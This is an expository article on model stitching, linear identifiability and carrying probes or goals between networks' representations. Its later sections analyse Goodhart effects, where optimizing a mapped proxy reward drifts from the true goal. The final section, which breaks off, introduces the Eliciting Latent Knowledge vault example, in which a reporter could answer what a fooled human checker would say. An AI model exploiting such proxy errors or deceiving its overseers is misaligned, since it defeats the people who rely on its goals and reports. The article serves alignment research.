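# Model stitching and learned mappings between neural network representations

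## What it means to connect two networks and carry a specification between them

Model stitching joins the lower part of one neural network to the upper part of another, with a small trainable map in between. It belongs to a family of methods that translate the internal states of one network into those of another. Researchers mostly use these maps to find out whether networks that do the same job work the same way internally.

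The maps might also let someone take a goal, reward or detector defined in terms of the internal states of one network, A, and apply it to a different network, B. Translating B's internal states into A's would avoid having to define it again. This use has a stricter requirement, because the translation must preserve whatever the goal, reward or detector depends on, and a map can score very well on the usual measures without doing that.

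### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation that runs in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or numbers that stand for words, and the last puts out the answer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with L layers as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. How a layer changes its numbers depends on its weights, which training adjusts gradually until the answers are good.

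Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is that neuron's activation. The list of all activations in the layer is the activation vector, or the representation of the input at that layer. Below, φ_A(x) is the vector that network A computes for an input x at a chosen layer, and φ_B(x) is the vector that network B computes for x at a chosen layer of its own.

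The vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature of the input, such as "this sentence is in French", corresponds to a direction in that space, which may span many axes. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, so reading off the feature takes one dot product, w · φ(x), where w is the direction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but accept a weaker version because people have successfully used such directions to read and change what language models do.

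### Why two networks do not share coordinates

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data with different seeds, will usually be about equally good, but neuron 17 in one has no particular relationship to neuron 17 in the other.

The simplest reason is relabelling. If we swap neurons 17 and 42 in a layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same but two entries of the activation vector change places. Training does not favor either order. A purely linear next step allows even more freedom. If that step computes Wh from the vector h, then for any invertible matrix M, a network could hold Mh instead of h and WM⁻¹ instead of W and produce the same result, since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh.

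Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured the effect in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they trained with three seeds on small pictures in 100 classes. In the last features before the output layer, the average correlation between a dimension under one seed and the same-numbered dimension under another was 0.003. They then used half of the test images to fit the best orthogonal map between the two sets of features. An orthogonal map can rotate, reflect or reorder the axes, in any combination, and it preserves all distances and angles. With this map applied, the correlation on the other half of the images rose to 0.813.

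There are also ways to compare two sets of activations without lining them up at all. Similarity indices do this, and a common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. If the rows of X and Y hold the two networks' activation vectors for the same inputs, with each column shifted to average zero, then

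CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either network's coordinates does not change it.

Language models also learn similar representations in coordinates that depend on the seed. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. Between models that differed only in seed, CKA was 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the layer, but the median cosine between the raw activation vectors was between −0.0004 and +0.0042. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Between models that shared a seed and differed in one row of one training batch, that median cosine was 0.82 to 0.96.

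Different seeds probably change more than the choice of coordinates, so a rotation would not always be enough to connect two networks. Li and Ni's correlation is still well below 1 after alignment, and they describe the choice of coordinates as only approximately free. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares five training runs each of several autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, and finds no single type of transformation that unifies the results. Researchers therefore need to test how much freedom a map needs in each case.

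### The carried specification

A specification, in the sense used here, is a function u defined on A's features that says what is wanted or what is to be detected. Its value for an input x is

u(φ_A(x)).

To apply it to B, one needs a map T that takes B's activation vectors to A's. The carried specification is then

u(T(φ_B(x))).

Suppose, for example, that A's layer has two neurons, one for how red an object is and one for how round, and that u detects redness by reading the first. A red brick might give (0.9, 0.1). Suppose B's layer holds the same information in the opposite order and at twice the scale, so the brick gives (0.2, 1.8). Applied directly to B's layer, u returns 0.2, which measures roundness instead of redness. If T first swaps the two numbers and halves them, u returns 0.9, the same redness value as in A.

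This T is an affine map, meaning one that multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector: T(h) = Mh + b. (Here b happens to be zero.) Affine maps are the usual choice, and they have a handy consequence when u is itself linear, as it is for most probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. If u(h) = w · h + c, then

u(T(h)) = (Mᵀw) · h + (w · b + c),

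so the carried probe is just another probe on B, with the direction Mᵀw in place of w.

With labelled examples of the property, it would often be sensible to train a new probe on B and skip the map. Carrying a specification is interesting when labels are scarce or hard to supply, because T can be fitted on ordinary unlabelled inputs. Using two sizes of the Pythia language model, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the smaller model, mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller one's space, and got accuracy similar to that of a probe trained directly on the larger model. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, since the two models come from the same family and were trained on the same data.

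### Where the question comes from

The question comes from work on artificial agents whose goals refer to their own model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the problem with an agent that has a goal about the movements of atoms and then adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic objects. The agent has to translate the old goal into the new model before it can plan again. Later work asks when a good translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make exactly the same predictions with different internal variables, and prove that one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's only under special conditions. The variable has to account for all the dependence between separate parts of what the agents observe, and any one part alone has to be enough to determine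 it, as with the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a definition that is closer to practice. They treat value as a weighted sum of features, and define a linear ontology translation as a linear map that turns the new features into exactly the old ones, so that T(φ_B(x)) = φ_A(x) for every x in the notation above. If such a map exists, every specification carries over without loss, but the definition does not guarantee that one exists between two trained networks.

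### Stitching B into A

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same kind of map from another side. A stitched model runs an input through B's lower layers, passes the result through T, and finishes the calculation with A's upper layers. Writing A_up for those upper layers, the stitched model computes

A_up(T(φ_B(x))).

B is the source and A is the receiver. The weights of both stay frozen, and only T, the stitching layer, learns anything. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, who built on a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi, define the stitching penalty as

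L(A_up ∘ T ∘ φ_B) − L(A),

where L is the loss on some task, for instance the error rate, and T is the best map of the permitted kind. A penalty of three percentage points means that replacing A's lower layers with B's costs three points of accuracy. A penalty of zero or less means that B's lower layers serve A's upper layers at least as well as A's own did.

The kind of map permitted matters. Bansal and colleagues point out that with no map at all, stitching fails even for two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons. Retraining all of A's upper layers allows so much freedom that the result can be good whatever B supplies, and in one of their tests this procedure failed to distinguish a trained source from a random one. A single affine layer is a compromise, with enough freedom to undo a change of coordinates and, one hopes, too little to learn the task by itself.

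There are two main ways to fit it, which Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, set side by side. Task-loss matching trains T so that the stitched model gets the right answers:

minimise over T the average of ℓ(A_up(T(φ_B(x))), y),

where y is the correct label for x and ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. Direct matching ignores the labels and asks for vectors close to the ones A would have produced:

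minimise over T the average of ‖T(φ_B(x)) − φ_A(x)‖.

For an affine T, direct matching is a linear regression, which has a closed-form solution. Task-loss matching requires gradient training, with the error backpropagated through A's frozen upper layers. Direct matching also penalizes errors in every direction of the vector, while task-loss matching does not constrain T in directions that A's upper layers ignore.

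In both cases T maps B's features to A's, which is the direction needed to carry a specification from A to B. A's upper layers are a function on A's features, just as u is, so a stitched model is a special case of a carried specification, where the thing carried is A's own way of doing its task. Stitching experiments are therefore relevant to carrying other specifications, but the evidence they give is limited, because a goal defined on A's features may depend on quite different features from the ones A's task needs.

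Some tools need a map from A to B instead. A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and using A's steering vector in B means writing into B's space. Chen and colleagues therefore fit maps in both directions at the same time, with a loss term that pushes each towards being the inverse of the other. Sparse features need both maps. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Detecting one of A's sparse features in B takes the map from B to A, and writing it into B takes the map from A to B.

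### Three questions about a map

Saying that a map from B to A "works" is vague, because there are three separate things to check.

The stitching penalty measures how well the stitched model performs, which depends on what A's upper layers can do with the mapped vectors. Those layers may use only a small part of the information in A's features. Suppose A sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the specification concerns whether there is a person in the background. If A's upper layers don't use the background, T can discard that information and the penalty will still be zero.

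The distance between T(φ_B(x)) and φ_A(x), on inputs not used to fit T, measures how well the map reproduces A's features. Similarity indices such as CKA only address a related question. A high CKA indicates that the two networks arrange the inputs similarly, but it provides no map, so there are no mapped features to which a detector could be applied. Good task performance doesn't show that the map reproduces A's features either, because two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues stress.

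We can test whether the specification gives the same values for both networks by comparing u(T(φ_B(x))) with u(φ_A(x)) on each input x, especially on pairs of situations that u is supposed to tell apart. A goal-relevant distinction is a difference between two situations that changes the value of u. If T maps B's vectors for the two situations to the same point, the distinction is lost, and no choice of u on A's side can recover it.

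If T reproduced A's vectors exactly on every input, the stitched model would match A and every verdict would agree. Fitted maps are only approximate, and whether an error changes a verdict depends on its direction as well as its size. For a linear specification with direction w, the two scores on an input x differ by w · (T(φ_B(x)) − φ_A(x)), so an error perpendicular to w has no effect, however large, but a small error along w can reverse the verdict.

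## Theory of when two networks must share a representation up to a linear map

For many common networks, if two networks give the same output probabilities, an exact linear translation, as Lang and Forré define it, provably exists between their last layers. The proof does not cover the middle layers, where most stitching happens, and its conclusion can fail even when the outputs differ very slightly.

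### Equal outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign a probability to each possible output y by the rule

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Here f(x) is the model's last representation of the input x, a list of m numbers, and g(y) is a vector of the same length that the model learns for the output y. GPT-style language models have this form, with the text so far as x and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as y. So do ordinary image classifiers, with the class label as y.

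Suppose networks A and B both have this form and give the same probability to every y for every x. Pick any output y₀ as a reference. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same number for both networks, so the right side must be too:

(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) · f_A(x) = (g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)) · f_B(x).

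One equation like this pins down f_A(x) in only one direction. So take m different outputs, and put their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) side by side as the columns of a square matrix, L_A for network A and L_B for network B. The m equations together become

L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x).

If the columns of L_A are linearly independent, L_A has an inverse, and

f_A(x) = M f_B(x), with M = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ.

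The matrix M does not depend on x, so it works for every input. If L_B also has an inverse, then so does M, and the map runs in both directions. Roeder and colleagues call this linear identifiability, meaning that the outputs determine the representation up to an invertible linear map. When the outputs are exactly equal, M can be calculated from the two networks' final weights alone, without fitting a map. The proof does not depend on how the lower layers compute f, so A and B can have quite different architectures as long as m and the set of outputs are the same.

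The diversity condition requires m independent difference vectors, and therefore at least m + 1 outputs. Language models usually meet it easily. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has m = 768 and chooses among about 50,000 tokens. Image classifiers often fail it. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, so with 100 classes, as in Li and Ni's experiment, the outputs supply at most 99 independent directions. The features could change along at least 413 other directions without changing any probability.

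### Why the middle layers escape

The log-probabilities depend on a middle layer's features through all the later layers, which can differ between the networks. The equations above do not apply because the log-probabilities are not dot products with these features.

Two networks can fail to share a representation up to a linear map even when neither has nonlinearities. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies networks that consist only of matrix multiplications, and shows that their hidden representations can change continuously while the output stays exactly the same. Some of these changes are only changes of coordinates, but others change what information the layer contains. When a hidden layer is wider than the task needs, the first matrix can encode extra information about the input in directions that the second matrix multiplies by zero. One network might encode a property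 there that the other discards, and then no map from the other network's hidden layer can recover it.

Roeder and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of four published sizes of GPT-2 correlated on about 2,000 sentences, after the best linear alignment of each pair of models. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. The four models have different widths and give different probabilities, so they don't meet the conditions of the theorem, and the experiment only shows a tendency in the direction it predicts.

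There is now a weaker theorem for middle layers too. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, assume that training always leads to the same outputs, and that the later layers never stretch or shrink the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L. Under these assumptions, the middle representations from two training runs agree up to a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

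ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root is 0 if the later layers preserve distances exactly. It is already 0.14 if they can distort distances by 1%, and 1.73 if they can double or halve them. A layer that sends different points to the same point has no finite L, so the theorem is silent about networks that discard information in their later layers, as classifiers generally do. Nelson and colleagues accept that the condition is difficult to test, though they note that several popular training techniques push networks towards it.

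Nelson and colleagues also measured how well pairs of separately trained models line up. For two copies of Pythia-160M, the best linear map left an average error of 0.131 times the diameter of the representation space, against 0.150 for the best rigid map and 0.219 for the best reordering of neurons. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, the three errors were 0.175, 0.206 and 0.382. They describe the alignment of the language models as excellent, which seems generous because typical points lie closer together than the diameter, so the error is a larger fraction of the typical distance between points.

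### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if a similar result holds when the outputs are close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input x is the sum over outputs y of p(y | x) · log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)), and is then averaged over inputs. Ordinary training of classifiers and language models minimises this divergence between the data and the model, up to a constant.

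*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their final representations remain far from linearly related.

A small case with four labels and m = 2 shows how their construction works. Network A places its output vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship at north, east, south and west, each with length ρ. It represents every photograph as a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the output vector for its label. Network B is the same, except that the output vectors for dog and truck have swapped places, and so have the representations of dog and truck photographs. In both networks a photograph of a cat scores ρ for "cat", 0 for the two neighbouring labels and −ρ for the opposite one. Both therefore predict "cat" with the same confidence and differ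 only in how they rank the other labels, with A ranking "dog" above "truck" and B ranking it below.

With ρ = 3, the KL divergence between these networks is about 0.13. With ρ = 10, it is below 0.0005, because the labels other than the most likely one get almost no probability. Raising ρ does not change the representations of the photographs, and no affine map aligns them, because cats and dogs are at right angles in A and opposite each other in B. A specification that separates animals from vehicles can do so with a straight line in A, but no straight line separates them in B, so the carried specification fails for every affine T.

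In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

The identifiability proof depends on the log-probabilities of m + 1 outputs, including very improbable ones. KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so differences on outputs to which both models assign very low probability barely affect it. Language models have many such outputs, because only a few tokens are plausible at most points in a text.

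Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, using a last representation of only two dimensions. Two runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in the first and between automobiles and horses in the second. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small, and two dimensions leave very little space for ten classes. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

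### Distances that do guarantee similarity

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a distance that takes improbable outputs seriously. Let s(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The main part of the distance is the standard deviation over inputs of

log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y),

at whichever label y makes it largest. There is a matching part in which inputs and labels trade roles, and two small terms that make the whole thing a proper metric. If this distance is at most ε, then L_Aᵀf_A and L_Bᵀf_B differ by at most 2mε, on a measure that is 0 when one is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The bound means something only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair were about 1.55 apart.

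*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, uses a simpler distance. It compares the two models' logits, which are the scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. Let D be the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logit vectors, each shifted to average zero. Then the mean canonical correlation between the last representations is at least 1 − D²/(mμ), where m is the number of directions in which one model's logits vary and μ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least.

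They also ask whether a small KL divergence at least forces D to be small. It does if both models give every output a probability of at least some τ below 1/3, because then

D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

But with 50,000 tokens τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

Their most relevant theorem for transferring a probe between models applies when a linear probe reads a concept perfectly from one model. The best linear probe for that concept on the other model then has an error of at most a constant times D². The constant depends on the concept and is large when the concept's direction has little effect on the first model's logits, so even this guarantee is weakest for such concepts.

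Nielsen and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The images were computer-generated birds in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour, and both class and attribute were linearly readable from the teacher's last layer. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a linear probe on their features recovered the attribute at barely above the chance rate of 3%. Students that matched logits instead were somewhat worse at the classes, but with the better of the two logit losses, the probe's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher.

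### Good stitchers in both directions

Stitching compares networks through a task, and Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out what a good result implies about the information in the two representations. Write Z_A and Z_B for the features of the two networks and Y for the correct answer. The conditional mutual information I(Z_A; Y | Z_B) is how much Z_A adds to what Z_B already reveals about Y. The two representations are functionally similar for the task if

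I(Z_A; Y | Z_B) = I(Z_B; Y | Z_A) = 0.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that this holds exactly when a stitcher with zero penalty exists in each direction. They assume that each network's upper layers already extract all the information about Y in its features, and they allow stitchers of any complexity.

Real stitching layers are much more limited, so they also prove a version with usable information, which counts only what a permitted family of predictors can extract. For a fixed receiver A and a fixed family of stitching layers, the usable information about Y that A's features have and B's lack equals the stitching penalty, measured in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero.

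Functional similarity requires a good stitcher in each direction. The input to a layer can always be stitched perfectly into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher, but stitching the output back into the input fails if the layer has discarded information. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, Almudévar and Ortega found that the two directions often gave quite different results. Carrying a detector from A to B requires only a good map from B to A, so the two-way requirement is stricter than necessary for that purpose.

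It can also require much less, because "information about Y" excludes anything in the input that does not help predict Y. Almudévar and Ortega can guarantee that similarity on one task extends to any coarser task, meaning one whose answer is a function of Y. They checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 larger groups, and the similarity scores for the groups were almost always at least as high as those for the classes. A specification that depends only on the class is therefore safe if the stitchers are perfect. The guarantee does not cover a specification that depends on something else, like the person in the background of the cat and dog photographs.

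The guarantee covers every property of the input only when the task is to reconstruct the input, which is a far stronger requirement than classification. Many of the layer pairs had high functional similarity even though neither representation could reconstruct the other well. All the experiments used supervised image models and compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only with other fully connected networks. How often this happens in language models is an open question.

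### Variables that another model is bound to contain

Wentworth and Lorell start from the structure of the world instead of a task or a layer of weights. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of what they observe, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. Each agent has an internal variable, Λ_A or Λ_B, that mediates between the parts, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable is known. Λ_A is a natural latent if it is also redundant, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine its value.

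If Λ_A is a natural latent, it is a function of Λ_B, whatever mediating variable B uses. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Λ_B, and that includes the value of Λ_A. Conversely, if Λ_A is not redundant, the translation fails for some model B. B could use X₁ as its variable, since X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, and Λ_A would then have to be a function of X₁ for the translation to work. The same argument applies to X₂.

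The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. If Λ_B mediates up to an error of ε₁ bits, and each part determines Λ_A up to ε₂ bits, the remaining uncertainty about Λ_A given Λ_B is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0. Unless the coin is almost fair, the second batch nearly always indicates which side won the majority in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, which is ε₂. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

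These conditions are very restrictive. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and the two parts have nothing else in common. The colour of a bicycle that spans both halves of a photograph is redundant, but it does not mediate between the halves if they also share lighting. Information about a person who appears only in the left half is not redundant, however important people are to the specification.

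The theorem also requires B's layer to account for all the dependence between the two parts of the input. A trained network may not meet this condition, because a classifier can be accurate using features that capture little of that dependence. Even if every condition holds, the theorem shows only that some function from Λ_B to Λ_A exists, and that function could be far too complicated for an affine stitching layer.

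## How a map with low loss can still lose a goal

Theory rarely guarantees an exact translation between two trained networks, so researchers fit T to data and judge it by its average loss. Certain conditions must hold for a low loss to protect the specification that T carries.

### When the error is small on every input

Suppose the value of u changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two feature vectors. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) Then for every input x,

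|u(T(φ_B(x))) − u(φ_A(x))| ≤ L · ‖T(φ_B(x)) − φ_A(x)‖,

so the error of the carried specification is at most L times the map's error on that input. For a linear specification u(h) = w · h + c, L is the length of w. If w has length 2 and T misses A's vector by 0.05, the two scores differ by at most 0.1. A detector that fires above 0.5 then gives the same verdict on both networks whenever A's score is below 0.4 or above 0.6.

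The bound also limits how much an agent can lose by choosing the option with the highest carried score. If the map's error is at most ε on every available option, the carried score is at most Lε too high for the chosen option and at most Lε too low for the best one. The chosen option is therefore at most 2Lε worse than the best.

This argument needs a limit on the largest error, but experiments usually report an average. If the average map error is ε, the average score error is at most Lε. The map's error can exceed 10ε on at most 10% of inputs, but those could be the inputs that matter for the goal. A limit that holds on every input may also be unattainable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find in *Correlated Proxies* that, in many realistic cases, a reward function that approximates the intended one still differs from it by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

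### Directions the task ignores

In the cat and dog example, suppose that A's layer has two features, a and b. A's upper layers use a to tell the animals apart and ignore b, which is 1 if there is a person in the background and 0 otherwise. The specification is u = b. b is 1 in 30% of the photographs, so its mean is 0.3. B's layer contains both features exactly, but T copies only a and outputs 0.3 for b for every photograph.

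The stitching penalty is then zero, but the carried specification returns 0.3 for every photograph, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every person. A map that output 1 − b would also have zero penalty, but it would make the detector fire only on photographs without people.

In task-loss matching, the gradient for the weights that produce T's output for b is zero, so training leaves them at their random starting values. If training also penalizes large weights, they shrink towards zero and the output becomes constant. Direct matching would recover b, but no map could recover it if B's own training had removed it, as happened to the bird attributes in the distillation experiment by Nielsen and colleagues.

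Bansal and colleagues count it as an advantage that stitching can ignore information a task doesn't need. Appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, although nothing useful has changed, whereas a stitching layer can discard the noise. Ignoring such information is sensible when measuring how well a representation serves a task, but it is a serious weakness when the map has to carry a specification.

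### Features with little variance

The usual score for direct matching is the share of the variance in A's features that the map explains. Suppose a and b are uncorrelated, with variances 99 and 1, and let u = b again. A map that reproduces a exactly but always outputs the mean of b explains 99% of the variance in A's features and none of the variance in u.

The error bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. L and the map's root-mean-square error are both 1, so the bound allows an error of 1, which is as large as the standard deviation of b.

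With enough data, an ordinary regression would find b whatever its variance, if B encodes b linearly. Regularized regressions are less reliable. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty of λ times the squared weights to the average squared error. If B's features are simply a and b, it multiplies each by variance / (variance + λ). With λ = 9, a shrinks to 92% of its proper size and b to 10%, yet the map still explains 98.5% of the variance. The mapped b still ranks inputs in the right order, but a detector with a fixed threshold would stop working.

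Rescaling A's features to equal variance before computing the score would expose the problem, because the map that loses b would then score 50%. Rescaling would also give equal weight to directions that contain mostly noise, so a low score afterward isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### Distinctions that rarely come up

If a distinction matters for 1 in 1,000 inputs, a map that loses it can still be right on the other 999, in which case accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is about ten images in a test set of 10,000. An accuracy of 95% measured on a test set of that size has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the drop would go unnoticed.

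Larger test sets help only slowly, because about 100,000 ordinary inputs yield only 100 examples of the rare situation. Searching for such examples deliberately takes less work. Researchers can compute u on A without labels, so they can search a large collection of inputs for unusual values of u, though the collection may not contain any.

A situation that is rare in the test data may become common once an agent acts on the carried specification. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but this relationship breaks down when a system learns to maximize speed, and commutes end up worse than under ordinary driving. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases like this, where optimization leads to situations in which a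 proxy no longer tracks the goal. The term comes from Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Choosing the option with the highest score

Selection can cause trouble even when the options are of exactly the same kind as the test inputs. Let v be an option's true value, u(φ_A(x)), and let e be the error, so that the carried score is v + e. Suppose v and e are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance. If we know only that the score is t, we have no reason to expect more of it to come from v than from e. Their expected values must add up to t, so each is t/2, and the expected true value of the chosen option is half its score. For Gaussian variables in general, the expected true value is

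t · Cov(v, score) / Var(score),

as *When is Goodhart Catastrophic*, a forum post, notes.

If the true values and the scoring errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3. The best option has a true value of about 3.2. The errors average zero over all the options, but the highest-scoring option usually has a large positive error.

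A map fitted by least squares does somewhat better, because its errors are not independent of v. It pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean. If u is linear, the variables are Gaussian, and the options come from the same distribution as the fitting data, the expected true value equals the score. Choosing the option with the highest score still won't reliably find the best one.

Selection on a Gaussian score is worth something in any case, since 2.3 is far above the average of zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this survives when the error is correlated with the true value, at least if v has the larger variance. At high scores the expected true value is the score multiplied by

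(Var(v) + Cov(v, e)) / (Var(v) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(v, e)).

If v has variance 4 and e has variance 1, this fraction is 0.8 when v and e are uncorrelated, 0.71 when their covariance is 1, and 1 when their covariance is −1.

Whether a map with low loss loses the goal depends largely on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a score is the sum of a value v and an error e, and v + e = 10. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the split 5 + 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 + 0. If both have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, 10 + 0 is about 3.7 times as likely as 5 + 5. With heavy tails, a high score usually comes from one extreme term, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is usually the error.

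In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the true value v and its tail is sufficiently heavier than v's, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold t approaches the average of all options as t grows, so extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and v has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

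A rare fault in the map can do similar damage. Suppose the true value v is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the carried score equals v for 999 of every 1,000 options but is 10 too high for the other one. The correlation between the score and v is 0.95. Among 10,000 options, about ten have the fault, and the best of those ten gets the highest score. Its true value is about 1.5 on average, while the best of all 10,000 options averages about 3.9.

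El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting about the top half, and 0.99 about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

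Selection can also do harm. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value is always positive and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it falls towards zero. In one version, it is only about 0.0025 at a threshold of 20. The danger is smaller if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, and selection then stays useful across the distributions that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes.

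An example in the discussion of *When is Goodhart Catastrophic* shows that a more accurate map is not always safer. Suppose the true value v has variance 1 and the error e has variance 4, so that options scoring 10 have a true value of 2 on average. If we then remove the error from every option whose true value lies outside the range −1 to 1, almost every option that scores 10 will have a large error and a true value of at most 1.

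Kwa and colleagues examined two language-model reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also think that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice. Their models scored text directly, so the result doesn't cover the errors that a map adds.

One remedy is to keep the agent close to its earlier behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when an agent maximizes an approximate reward minus a penalty for departing from a base policy. Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in how often each situation comes up. This helps because the average error can rise by at most the standard deviation of e times √χ². For the faulty map above, that standard deviation is 0.32. An agent that chose only faulty options would have a χ² of 999,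 which gives a limit of 10, and the average error does rise by that much. If no option becomes more than four times as likely as before, χ² is at most 3 and the rise at most 0.55. The drawback is that the agent can't do much that was very unlikely under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues show that the more common KL penalty gives no such protection against heavy-tailed errors.

### A map that imitates the checker

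So far A's own verdict has counted as the truth. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what happens when the verdicts come from someone who can be fooled by appearances. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that described its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses camera footage and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People want to know whether the diamond will really be there, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can supply training answers only for cases where they can tell what happened. In the notation used here, the predictor is B, the human model of the world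 takes the place of A, and the reporter is T followed by u.

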